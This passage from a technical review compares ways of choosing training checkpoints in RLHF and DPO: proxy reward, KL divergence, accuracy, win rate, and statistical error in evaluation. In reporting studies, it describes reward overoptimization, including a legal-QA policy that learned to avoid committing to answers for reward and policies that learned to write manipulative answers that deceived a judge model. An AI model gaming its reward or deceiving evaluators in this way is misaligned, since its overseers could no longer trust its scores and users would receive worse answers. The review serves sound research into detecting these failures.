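The proxy reward never falls, while the gold reward rises, falls and rises again. Reading a handful of answers from each checkpoint is therefore a poor way to find the peak. The gold reward model also scores the answer "pothole" above "sponge", the usual solution, so it is an imperfect substitute for human judgment.

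### How much optimization the preference data can support

A larger preference dataset should allow more optimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely improved on chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed a formula for the effect of dataset size in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026).

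In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a random fraction $p$ of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards. If a policy learns from $M$ comparisons and has a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy, its expected gain in gold reward is at most

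$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The $K$ term limits how selective the policy can be. A KL divergence of $K$ allows about as much selection as picking the best of $e^K$ answers, and the best of $n$ normal draws is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. The other term limits how much the policy can learn from the data. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answers, so even a perfect learner can't expect to do better than the best of those $2pM$.

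Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable dataset and policy can come within a constant factor of this limit, even when the labels are noisy. They conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 to the budget, and going from 600 to 300,000 adds about 6.2. For best-of-n sampling, the number of samples worth drawing therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Developers can't calculate a stopping point from the formula, because $p$ is unknown in practice.

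The theory also explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the data. With that proxy, the policy's expected gold reward always equals its expected proxy reward, so a larger budget can't lower the gold reward. Real reward models can overrate unfamiliar answers, so optimizing against them can lower it.

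#### The experimental test

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and scored 8,192 stored answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they found the amount of optimization that gave the highest gold reward, then checked how this maximum grew with the amount of data.

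For ten versions of the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the maximum. Using $\log M$ instead explained 99.0%, $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%, and a straight line explained 57.1%. More data clearly brings diminishing returns, but the first two curves fit almost equally well. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better than $\log M$ with the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, while $\log M$ fit slightly, but not significantly, better with the smallest proxy and noisy labels.

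These fits concern the height of the peak, while the advice about where to stop rests on the theory. The experiment could not fully test that advice for the largest datasets, because best-of-8,192 sampling has a KL divergence of only 8, whereas $\log M$ for 300,000 comparisons is 12.6. Aouad and colleagues also reweighted the stored answers to imitate reinforcement learning, but they didn't train a policy or use human labels, and they name both as future work.

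### When KL divergence works as a stopping rule

KL divergence is most useful when a developer repeats a training setup they have already tested. If win rates in one run peaked at a divergence of 20, that is a reasonable place to stop another run with the same reward model, algorithm and settings. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers also watch KL divergence closely because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

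A universal threshold would not work because KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, not whether the change is good. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a policy that got worse while its KL divergence remained very low. During training on legal questions, the policy learned to avoid committing to an answer, which earned a higher reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while the share of correct answers to 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence in the training log rose only from 0.0009 to 0.007. These values may not be comparable with those from Stiennon and colleagues, because some training software averages the divergence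 over tokens instead of summing it over the whole answer. Whatever the scale, a divergence limit loose enough to allow useful training would probably not have stopped this run in time.

It is also a mistake to stop training while the policy is still improving. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained one policy on an ordinary reward model and another on a reward model fine-tuned to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, both without a KL penalty. Both policies moved so far that a limit on KL divergence from the starting policy would have rejected them. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model performed poorly, but the other performed well in comparisons with human-written answers.

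### When proxy reward works as a selection rule

Ouyang and colleagues used reward model scores to choose a checkpoint for InstructGPT, but they did so during supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-3 on labelers' example answers for 16 epochs. Validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts held-out example answers, showed overfitting after one epoch, but further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings. They therefore selected the final supervised model by its reward model score on validation prompts. They found that this score predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

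One likely reason is that validation loss penalizes a language model for giving a low probability to a particular example answer, even if the model would write an equally good one. The reward model instead scores the language model's own answer.

Ouyang and colleagues used the same method to select the baselines they trained on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks. On FLAN, the reward levelled off after about 400,000 examples, and they kept the highest-scoring checkpoint, at 896,000 examples. They started reinforcement learning from separate supervised models, which were trained for two epochs rather than selected by reward, and ran it for a fixed 256,000 episodes.

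Proxy reward was a reasonable guide here because none of the candidates had been trained to maximize it. Choosing the model with the highest proxy reward from among a few learning rates and training lengths exploits the reward model's errors only slightly. During reinforcement learning, however, every update pushes proxy reward up, so the last checkpoint often has the highest proxy reward even if its answers aren't the best.

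Proxy reward is still better than KL divergence for comparing optimization methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers rated best-of-n and PPO summaries similar in quality when their average reward was the same. Gao and colleagues also found the two methods more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. However, PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, and it later reached a higher peak in gold reward.

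#### Held-out prompts, same judge

Scoring checkpoints on held-out prompts doesn't solve the problem if the scores come from the reward model or judge used in training. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) selects checkpoints this way, and its held-out reward rose along with its training reward, which is evidence against memorization of the training prompts. But a policy that has learned to write responses the judge overrates would do the same on new prompts, and the paper acknowledges that it has not yet measured how well the judge agrees with people or with other judges.

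Proxy reward sometimes peaks and then falls during training, and even a clear peak can be hard to interpret. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which trained a model to generate images of people wearing chosen clothes, the reward from one rubric-based judge peaked near iteration 40 and then collapsed. The share of rubric items the judge marked as failed dropped to 3% at the peak and rose to 19% by the end. The paper attributes this to the judge giving different verdicts on images of similar quality, so the peak in reward may not have been a peak in quality.

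### Updating the reward model during training

If the reward model becomes unreliable as the policy changes, a developer can update the reward model instead of stopping training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the policy's current answers after each epoch of PPO. In its experiment, the true reward rose faster than it did with a frozen reward model.

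Gao and colleagues calculated what repeated retraining might achieve. If a run covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, their formula becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances add up. The extra gain, $b\,d\log k$, grows so slowly that going from three stages to nine adds only as much as going from one to three. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested retraining with a gold reward model and found a similar pattern, in which overoptimization decreased from one iteration to the next but the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting from the original policy at each iteration was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the policy could be optimized.

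Updating the reward model makes the proxy reward curve harder to interpret, because a jump in the score may come from the new reward model rather than from better answers. To compare checkpoints from before and after an update, the developer has to score them all with the same version of the reward model.

### Stopping on independent evidence

The remaining option is to stop training when a measure it does not optimize begins to fall. *EvalStop* (2026) automates this for platforms that run many training jobs at once, by monitoring each policy's scores on separate evaluations. In a simulated mix of healthy and overoptimized runs, 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimized, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point produced far more false alarms, and waiting for the training loss to level off caught only about half as many overoptimized runs. The method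 has not yet been tested on real training runs.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested early stopping on a policy trained from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Training stopped when a statistical detector found signs that the policy was exploiting the reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, this policy had a substantially higher win rate than one trained with the same reward model and no early stopping. It also beat a policy trained with a KL penalty, which restricts all changes to the policy, including useful ones.

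## Choosing a checkpoint in direct preference optimization

In DPO, either metric can be used to choose a checkpoint, because every checkpoint has both an accuracy and a win rate. Accuracy is easier to measure, since it requires no generation and no judge. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the checkpoint where training has raised the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one on the largest share of validation pairs. Its method trains on several datasets in turn, starting each from the checkpoint chosen on the previous one, so a bad choice would affect every later stage.

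### The DPO loss

For a single preference pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

The margin $m$ is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. Before training, the policy and the starting policy are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693, on every pair. The loss falls when the preferred answer's probability rises relative to the rejected answer's, even if both probabilities shrink.

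When $\beta$ is small, the policy has to move far from the starting policy to produce a given margin. A small $\beta$ therefore allows large departures, as a weak KL penalty does in reinforcement learning.

### Implicit reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Implicit reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}>\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

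In direct preference optimization, accuracy computed from the implicit reward depends on how the likelihoods of the two answers have changed since the start of training, while ranking accuracy depends only on which answer is more likely now. Training can make the preferred answer much more likely relative to the rejected one and still leave the policy more likely to write the rejected one.

Chen and colleagues derive the loss at which the ranking becomes correct. Let $c=\log\frac{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}$, which is positive if the starting policy favours the rejected answer. Then the ranking is correct exactly when

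$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $c=20$, implicit reward accuracy counts the pair as correct once the loss drops below 0.693, but the policy ranks the preferred answer higher only once the loss drops below 0.127. By then, training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million. If the starting policy instead favoured the preferred answer by the same amount ($c=-20$), the ranking would stay correct until the loss rose above 2.13, even though training had lowered the preferred answer's relative probability.

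Ratios this large are common because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers have tiny probabilities. In one pair from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answer is a long paragraph about choosing a VPN service and the rejected one is "You're welcome." For this pair, $c$ is 457.6, so with $\beta=0.1$ the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ before the ranking flipped.

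Some wrong rankings would remain even after perfect training. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$ and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the example with $c=20$, the ranking flips only if more than 88% of people prefer $y_w$. If 75% do, the optimal policy is still about 8,000 times as likely to write the rejected answer as $y_w$, so low ranking accuracy doesn't prove that training failed.

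### How rarely DPO corrects a ranking

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of a range of open models. On most of the datasets, preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly, even when each answer's log-probability was divided by its length. The exception was a synthetic dataset, where they reached about 95%, but so did models without preference training. DPO seemed to make little difference. On HH-RLHF test pairs, Zephyr's length-adjusted accuracy went from 49.5% before DPO to 50.9% after, and Tulu 2's went from 51.8% to 51.4%.

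They also compared actual ranking accuracy with what perfect training would achieve on a dataset with four human votes per pair. Without the length adjustment, Zephyr scored 42%, while perfect training would have scored between 90% and 100%, depending on $\beta$. That range is probably too high, because the calculation treats four unanimous votes as 99.9% support. Four people could easily agree on a pair even if the wider population would split 80 to 20.

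GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B were each trained on HH-RLHF with three random seeds to see how rankings change during training. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, Pythia had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it had originally ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because margins grew on pairs it already ranked correctly.

The gradient helps explain this. DPO increases each margin $m$ with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at the start of training. For the pair with $c=20$, this factor has fallen to 0.12 by the time the ranking is about to flip. Pairs with larger $c$ need a larger margin to flip, and the factor is even smaller by then.

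### Win rate peaks while the loss keeps falling

Chen and colleagues then tracked win rate through a DPO run with Pythia-2.8B. At each checkpoint, GPT-4 compared the model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the starting policy. Win rate and ranking accuracy both rose early in training, but win rate later fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Training and test loss were still falling, so a developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have missed the peak in win rate.

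In a second experiment, they multiplied $c$ in the loss by factors between 0 and 2, which changes how strongly the starting policy influences training. With factors of 1.25 or more, win rate and ranking accuracy rose and fell together from one model to the next. They conclude that ranking accuracy is informative about win rate only while the policy stays close to the starting policy.

The win rate evidence comes from one fairly small model, one dataset and one judge. The 500 prompts came from the training set, although the study also plots test-set results. A win rate based on 500 comparisons has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small dips between neighbouring checkpoints are weak evidence of a real decline.

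Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, ran a much larger set of experiments on the Reddit summarization task. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs for one epoch, using seven values of $\beta$ and three loss functions: DPO, IPO and SLiC. DPO always rewards a larger margin, IPO pulls each margin towards a fixed target, and SLiC stops rewarding a larger margin once it is large enough. GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones.

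With small values of $\beta$, most policies reached their highest win rate after a quarter of the epoch and then got worse as their KL divergence grew. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model was more robust and showed little or no decline with IPO. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these win rates well, so overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model.

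Implicit reward accuracy was of little use for finding the best checkpoint. It had little or no correlation with win rate across checkpoints trained with DPO or SLiC. Checkpoints trained with IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Within each model size, there was no correlation. Training loss was no more useful for choosing a checkpoint.

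The problem also appears in larger models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trained four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured their win rates against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2. With DPO, every model's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped considerably. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was again not the best one. The win rate peaked after a quarter of an epoch in one study and after a few epochs in this one, so developers can't safely copy a stopping point from another run.

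#### Reconciling the two results

Chen and colleagues found a strong relationship between accuracy and win rate that reversed during training, whereas Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found almost none. The results differ partly because they measured different kinds of accuracy. Implicit reward accuracy depends only on the direction of change, so even a tiny update can make a pair count as correct. It can therefore be high before the policy has changed enough to affect its answers, and stay high long after the answers have got worse.

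The two studies also analysed their checkpoints differently, which can change the correlation between accuracy and win rate. For example, if accuracy at five checkpoints is 56%, 60%, 64%, 68% and 72%, and win rate is 50%, 58%, 61%, 58% and 50%, the correlation is 0.97 over the first three checkpoints, −0.97 over the last three, and zero over all five. Chen and colleagues followed one run closely from its start, so they could see win rate both rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues pooled checkpoints from many runs, and their runs with small values of $\beta$ were often already past the peak in win rate after a quarter of an epoch.

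A developer can't use either kind of accuracy alone to find the checkpoint where win rate peaks, because rising accuracy doesn't show whether win rate is still rising.

### Where the probability goes

The DPO loss depends only on the two answers in each pair, so it places no direct limit on the probability of any other answer. Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt: one good, one mediocre and one terrible. The dataset only compares the good answer with the mediocre one. The table shows three checkpoints with $\beta=0.1$ and a judge that always prefers the better answer and counts identical answers as ties.

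| | Start | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Mediocre answer | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Terrible answer | 10% | 10% | 69% |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.622 | 0.528 |
| Pair ranked correctly? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Win rate against the starting policy | 50% | 64% | 28% |

The late checkpoint has the lowest loss because it has almost eliminated the mediocre answer. Both kinds of accuracy are 100% at the early and late checkpoints, yet the late policy gives a terrible answer more than two-thirds of the time. DPO doesn't generate answers during training, so nothing in the data corrects this mistake. A reinforcement learning run would generate the terrible answer, and the reward model could then penalize it.

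Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give a simpler case. If a dataset contains one pair twice, with opposite labels, the loss is at its minimum whenever the policy has changed both answers' probabilities by the same factor. If the answers start with equal probabilities, the policy could reach this minimum by giving each answer 50%, or by giving nearly all the probability to a third answer that isn't in the dataset. They also trained a small network on a single preference between two paths through a tree of choices. With all three loss functions, a substantial share of the probability moved to paths outside the data. For DPO, this share varied considerably between runs.

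Training a real language model on the pairs can improve unseen answers as well as harm them, which is presumably why win rate rises at first. The examples show how the loss and win rate can diverge, but they can't be used to predict when this will happen in a particular run.

### Win rate-correspondence

Zhang and Ranganath turn this problem into a test for training objectives. An objective $\mathcal{O}$ has win rate-correspondence if every improvement in it also improves the win rate $W$:

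$$\mathcal{O}(\pi)>\mathcal{O}(\pi')\;\Rightarrow\;W(\pi)>W(\pi')$$

Maximizing win rate directly passes this test by definition. DPO fails it, even though it leads to the same policy as the KL-penalized objective of reinforcement learning when the data is ideal and optimization is perfect. Knowing that the two objectives share an optimum doesn't help a developer choose a checkpoint, because the developer has to rank imperfect policies.

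The failure is partly because the pairs are fixed, as in the table above, but DPO would still fail if every pair contained a fresh answer from the current policy and were labeled with its exact preference probability. In the next example, people prefer answer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60%, and A to C 93%. Each row is a possible policy, $\beta$ is 1, and each pair contains one answer from that policy and one from the starting policy.

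| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.693 | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.686 | 51% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.860 | 78% |
| 3 | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.588 | 69% |
| 4 | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.638 | 71% |

(The policies are Zhang and Ranganath's. The losses and win rates are recalculated from the probabilities, because the values printed in the paper for policies 1 and 2 don't match them.)

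Policy 2 writes the best answer 80% of the time, but its loss is higher than the untrained policy's. It has almost stopped writing B, so its implicit reward for B is far below that for C, although people slightly prefer B to C. This error adds heavily to the loss, but it barely affects win rate because policy 2 so rarely writes B. Policy 4 has a higher win rate than policy 3 and a slightly lower KL divergence from the starting policy, yet its loss is higher. The KL penalty therefore can't explain why policy 3 has the lower DPO loss.

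Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of by loss. They also suggest that the failure of win rate-correspondence explains why developers often get good results by stopping after a single epoch, well before validation loss shows any overfitting. The mathematics shows only that loss can be misleading. The experiments with Pythia and the larger models provide evidence of how often this happens in practice, and they support the recommendation.

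### The cost of measuring win rate

The main objection to this advice is cost, because every win rate requires new answers and a judgment on each.

Judging the checkpoints of a single run with a model takes a modest amount of compute. Ten checkpoints with 500 prompts each require 5,000 comparisons, or 10,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Training often takes more compute than judging. The five-epoch DPO runs by Chen and colleagues took about 48 GPU-hours per seed for Pythia-2.8B. The number of judgments grows quickly when a developer tries different settings. The summarization experiments covered 63 combinations of model size, loss and $\beta$, and needed more than 60,000 judgments, with at least four checkpoints per combination and 256 prompts per checkpoint.

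The objection is stronger if humans must judge the outputs, since 5,000 human comparisons for one run would be slow and expensive. It is also stronger when checkpoints are close in quality. With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about three points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to choose between two good checkpoints.

Accuracy alone is not a good substitute for win rate, however little compute it takes to measure. If the two are unrelated within a run, measuring accuracy on more pairs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't help identify the checkpoint with the highest win rate.

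### A cheaper signal: the preferred answer's reward

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, proposes checking whether the average implicit reward of the preferred answers is positive. This requires no generation, since it uses the same probabilities as the DPO loss. A negative value means that the policy is, on average, less likely than the starting policy to write the preferred answers. In the example with three answers, the reward would be positive at the early checkpoint, where the good answer rose from 40% to 70%, and negative at the late one, where it fell to 30%.

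Tang trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle customer service tasks with software tools. The 161 preference pairs came from places where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task diverged. Tang tried 16 combinations of $\beta$, learning rate and training length and published details for three.

| Result on the tasks | Preferred answer's reward | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
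| Improved | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 |
| Overfitted, with a collapse in banking tasks | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 |
| Severe loss of ability in airline and retail tasks | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 |

The model that collapsed most severely had the highest accuracy and the largest margin. Only the sign of the preferred answer's reward separated the good configuration from the two bad ones. The result is a useful warning against choosing a checkpoint by accuracy, but it is weak evidence for the new rule, because the study used one model, had no error bars, and drew its training pairs and its evaluation from the same set of tasks. The improvement was also small, from 0.338 to 0.355, and was measured in average task reward rather than win rate.

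The rule would also fail in a common DPO setup. Developers often fine-tune the starting policy on the preferred answers before running DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that these answers then resemble samples from the starting policy, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}\right]\approx-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi\big)\le 0$$

Almost any change to the policy would therefore make the average reward of the preferred answers negative. In the summarization experiments, win rate rose at first as this reward fell, then declined. A rule that required a positive reward would have rejected the best checkpoints. Tang's preferred actions, by contrast, came from the agent's successful attempts, so a better policy could reasonably make them more likely.

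A sharp drop in the preferred answer's reward may still be a reason to measure win rate at that checkpoint. How large a drop matters would depend on the setup, and a developer would need to measure some win rates to find out.

### Fresh pairs and more cautious policies

Developers can also reduce the conflict by changing the training. Chen and colleagues suggest adding new on-policy pairs when win rate and ranking accuracy begin to diverge. In the example with three answers, about 43% of random pairs from the late checkpoint would contain exactly one terrible answer. Training on those pairs with DPO, once they are labeled, would make that answer less likely.

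Pairs from the starting policy offer less protection, because only 18% of them would contain exactly one terrible answer in this example, and almost none would if the starting policy hardly ever wrote one. Fresh pairs don't restore win rate-correspondence, as the table of four policies shows, so they may delay a drop in win rate without making the loss a reliable guide to win rate.

Barla and colleagues keep the original dataset but use it differently. Their method, PEPO, splits the pairs into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It then generates answers using the lowest of the policies' adjusted probabilities, which favours answers that are likely under all of them. If a bad answer becomes more likely under one policy but remains unlikely under the others, the combined policy will rarely generate it.

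When PEPO used two policies for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama, the win rate rose and then levelled off instead of dropping. Where the win rate levels off, stopping at the wrong checkpoint lowers it much less. More policies made the results worse for the 7-billion-parameter models because each policy had less data. PEPO also generates answers more slowly than ordinary DPO. Its formal guarantee covers only tabular policies, so the evidence for real language models is experimental.

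## Combining the two metrics to select a checkpoint

Because accuracy takes far less work to measure than win rate, a developer can use accuracy to discard weak reward models early and save win rate for the later choices:

1. Measure each reward model's accuracy on pairs that resemble the intended use, and drop the clearly poor ones.
2. Try out the remaining reward models with best-of-n sampling or a short training run.
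3. Train a policy with the best one and compare its checkpoints by win rate, using a judge that neither trained the reward model nor labeled its data.
4. Have people confirm the choice on prompts that played no part in it.

### Screening and trial runs

The preference pairs used to screen reward models should contain prompts like those the policy will receive and answers like those it generates, because accuracy on a public dataset may not carry over to these prompts and answers. The accuracy cut-off should be low, since accuracy is better for excluding poor reward models than for ranking good ones.

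Sampling error is another reason for a low cut-off. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ independent right-or-wrong questions as

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a reward model ranks 70% of 500 pairs correctly, that accuracy has a standard error of 2.0 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between 66% and 74%.

The formula understates the standard error when several pairs share a prompt, because a reward model that misjudges one of them is more likely to misjudge the others. If each prompt has $m$ pairs and the results within a prompt have correlation $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With 500 pairs from 50 prompts and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises from 2.0 to 3.4 points. Miller found that correcting for such clusters tripled the standard error on a reading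 test with many questions about each passage. Win rates need the same correction if the prompts come in groups, such as translations of one question.

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest way to test a candidate reward model. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should also do a short training run with each candidate, because a reward model that does well with best-of-n can still lead to a weak policy when used for training.

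A short run also shows whether the reward model gives different rewards to the policy's answers. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this by the share of answer pairs in a group that get identical rewards. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the policy can't learn from those comparisons.

One failed run isn't enough to reject a reward model, because the cause may be poor optimization. When Zhang and Ranganath replaced a learned reward model with the oracle that judged their win rates, the win rate fell in all eight combinations of dataset and KL penalty, although the change should have raised it. In one combination, it was 42% with the oracle and 70% with the learned model. The oracle scored each answer against a randomly drawn answer from the starting policy, which may have added noise. Zhang and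 Ranganath attribute the drop to optimization difficulties and suggest running several seeds.

### Keeping the judge separate from the reward model

If the judge helped to train the policy, its judgments partly measure how well the policy has learned the judge's preferences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned copies of a smaller model on each set of answers and had the three large models judge the copies against one another.

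GPT-4o and Gemini each favored the copy trained on its own answers. The bias score on AlpacaEval's prompts was about 18%, the score that would result if a copy won 59% of comparisons with the related judge and 41% with the other. There was almost no bias between GPT-4o and Llama, so the size of the bias depends on the pair of models. A judge that labeled the preference pairs could pass on its preferences through the reward model in much the same way.

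A separate judge can expose overoptimization. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to label data for smaller judges, then used those judges to reward policies during training. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, the policies' rewards kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell.

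When the smaller judges did reason first, the policies also scored highly with gpt-oss-120b, but they did so by learning to write manipulative answers that deceived it. One of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Arena-Hard benchmark, as judged by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. Liu and colleagues found the manipulation by reading the answers. A separate judge is a useful safeguard, but people still need to read the policy's answers.

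### The luckiest checkpoint

The standard error formula also applies to win rates if each comparison is a win or a loss. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.5 points.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate adds a bias, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. Suppose $K$ checkpoints are equally good, and their measured win rates have standard error $\sigma$ and errors with correlation $\rho$. The winner's score is then too high by an average of

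$$\kappa_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. For ten checkpoints $\kappa_K$ is 1.54, so with independent errors the best of them appears about 2.7 points better than it is.

Errors usually aren't independent. Chen and Li (2026) point out in *When the Winner's Curse Protects* that checkpoints from one base model often succeed and fail on the same prompts. An easy set of prompts then raises every score without favouring any checkpoint. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, the overstatement falls to 1.9 points.

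Selecting by win rate is still worthwhile when the checkpoints' true win rates differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive how much of the winner's lead is real. If the true win rates of ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the measurement errors are independent with the same standard deviation, the winner will appear 3.8 points better than the average checkpoint, and on average half of that lead will be real.

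The bias also affects rules of thumb. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a win rate above 55% on at least 500 prompts as a meaningful improvement. This is reasonable for one checkpoint chosen in advance, because with 500 prompts 55% is 2.2 standard errors above 50%. But if a developer tests ten checkpoints that are no better than the reference, and their errors are independent, there is about a 12% chance that at least one will pass.

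In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the bias on real leaderboards. Correcting for it lowered the top score among 208 models on AlpacaEval 2 from 77.8% to 77.3%. The correction is small partly because few models scored close to the leader. Checkpoints from the same run are often much closer together. When Xu and colleagues chose the leader of each of 14 benchmarks on half of the tasks and rescored it on the other half, its score dropped by 2.4 points on average.

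Reusing a small prompt set for many decisions can make the bias much worse. Hu and Tang studied systems that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. With 16 reused test items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on new items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Developers who tune learning rates, penalties and training lengths on one set of prompts run the same risk.

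### Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts

Two checkpoints should answer the same prompts, so that differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel out. The standard error of the gap between their win rates is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

On 805 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints' win rates, when both are near 50%, is 2.5 points if their results are uncorrelated and 1.8 points if the correlation is 0.5. An evaluator who reports only the two win rates loses this extra precision.

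If each result is a win or a loss, the evaluator can also use an exact test, McNemar's, which ignores every prompt on which both checkpoints beat the reference or both lose to it. Suppose 190 of the 805 prompts remain, and A beats the reference on 110 of them and B on the other 80. If the checkpoints were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The 3.7-point gap in win rate would not be significant if the evaluator treated the two win rates as independent.

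Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts needed. To detect a true gap $\delta$ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, an evaluator needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2}$$

prompts, where $v$ is the variance of the difference between the two checkpoints' scores on a single prompt. In Miller's example, with graded scores and $v=1/9$, detecting a gap of three points takes 969 questions. Win-or-loss verdicts are noisier. With the same level of disagreement as in the McNemar example, $v$ is about 0.235, and the evaluator needs about 2,050 prompts. With 805 prompts, the smallest gap that the evaluator can reliably detect is nearly five points.

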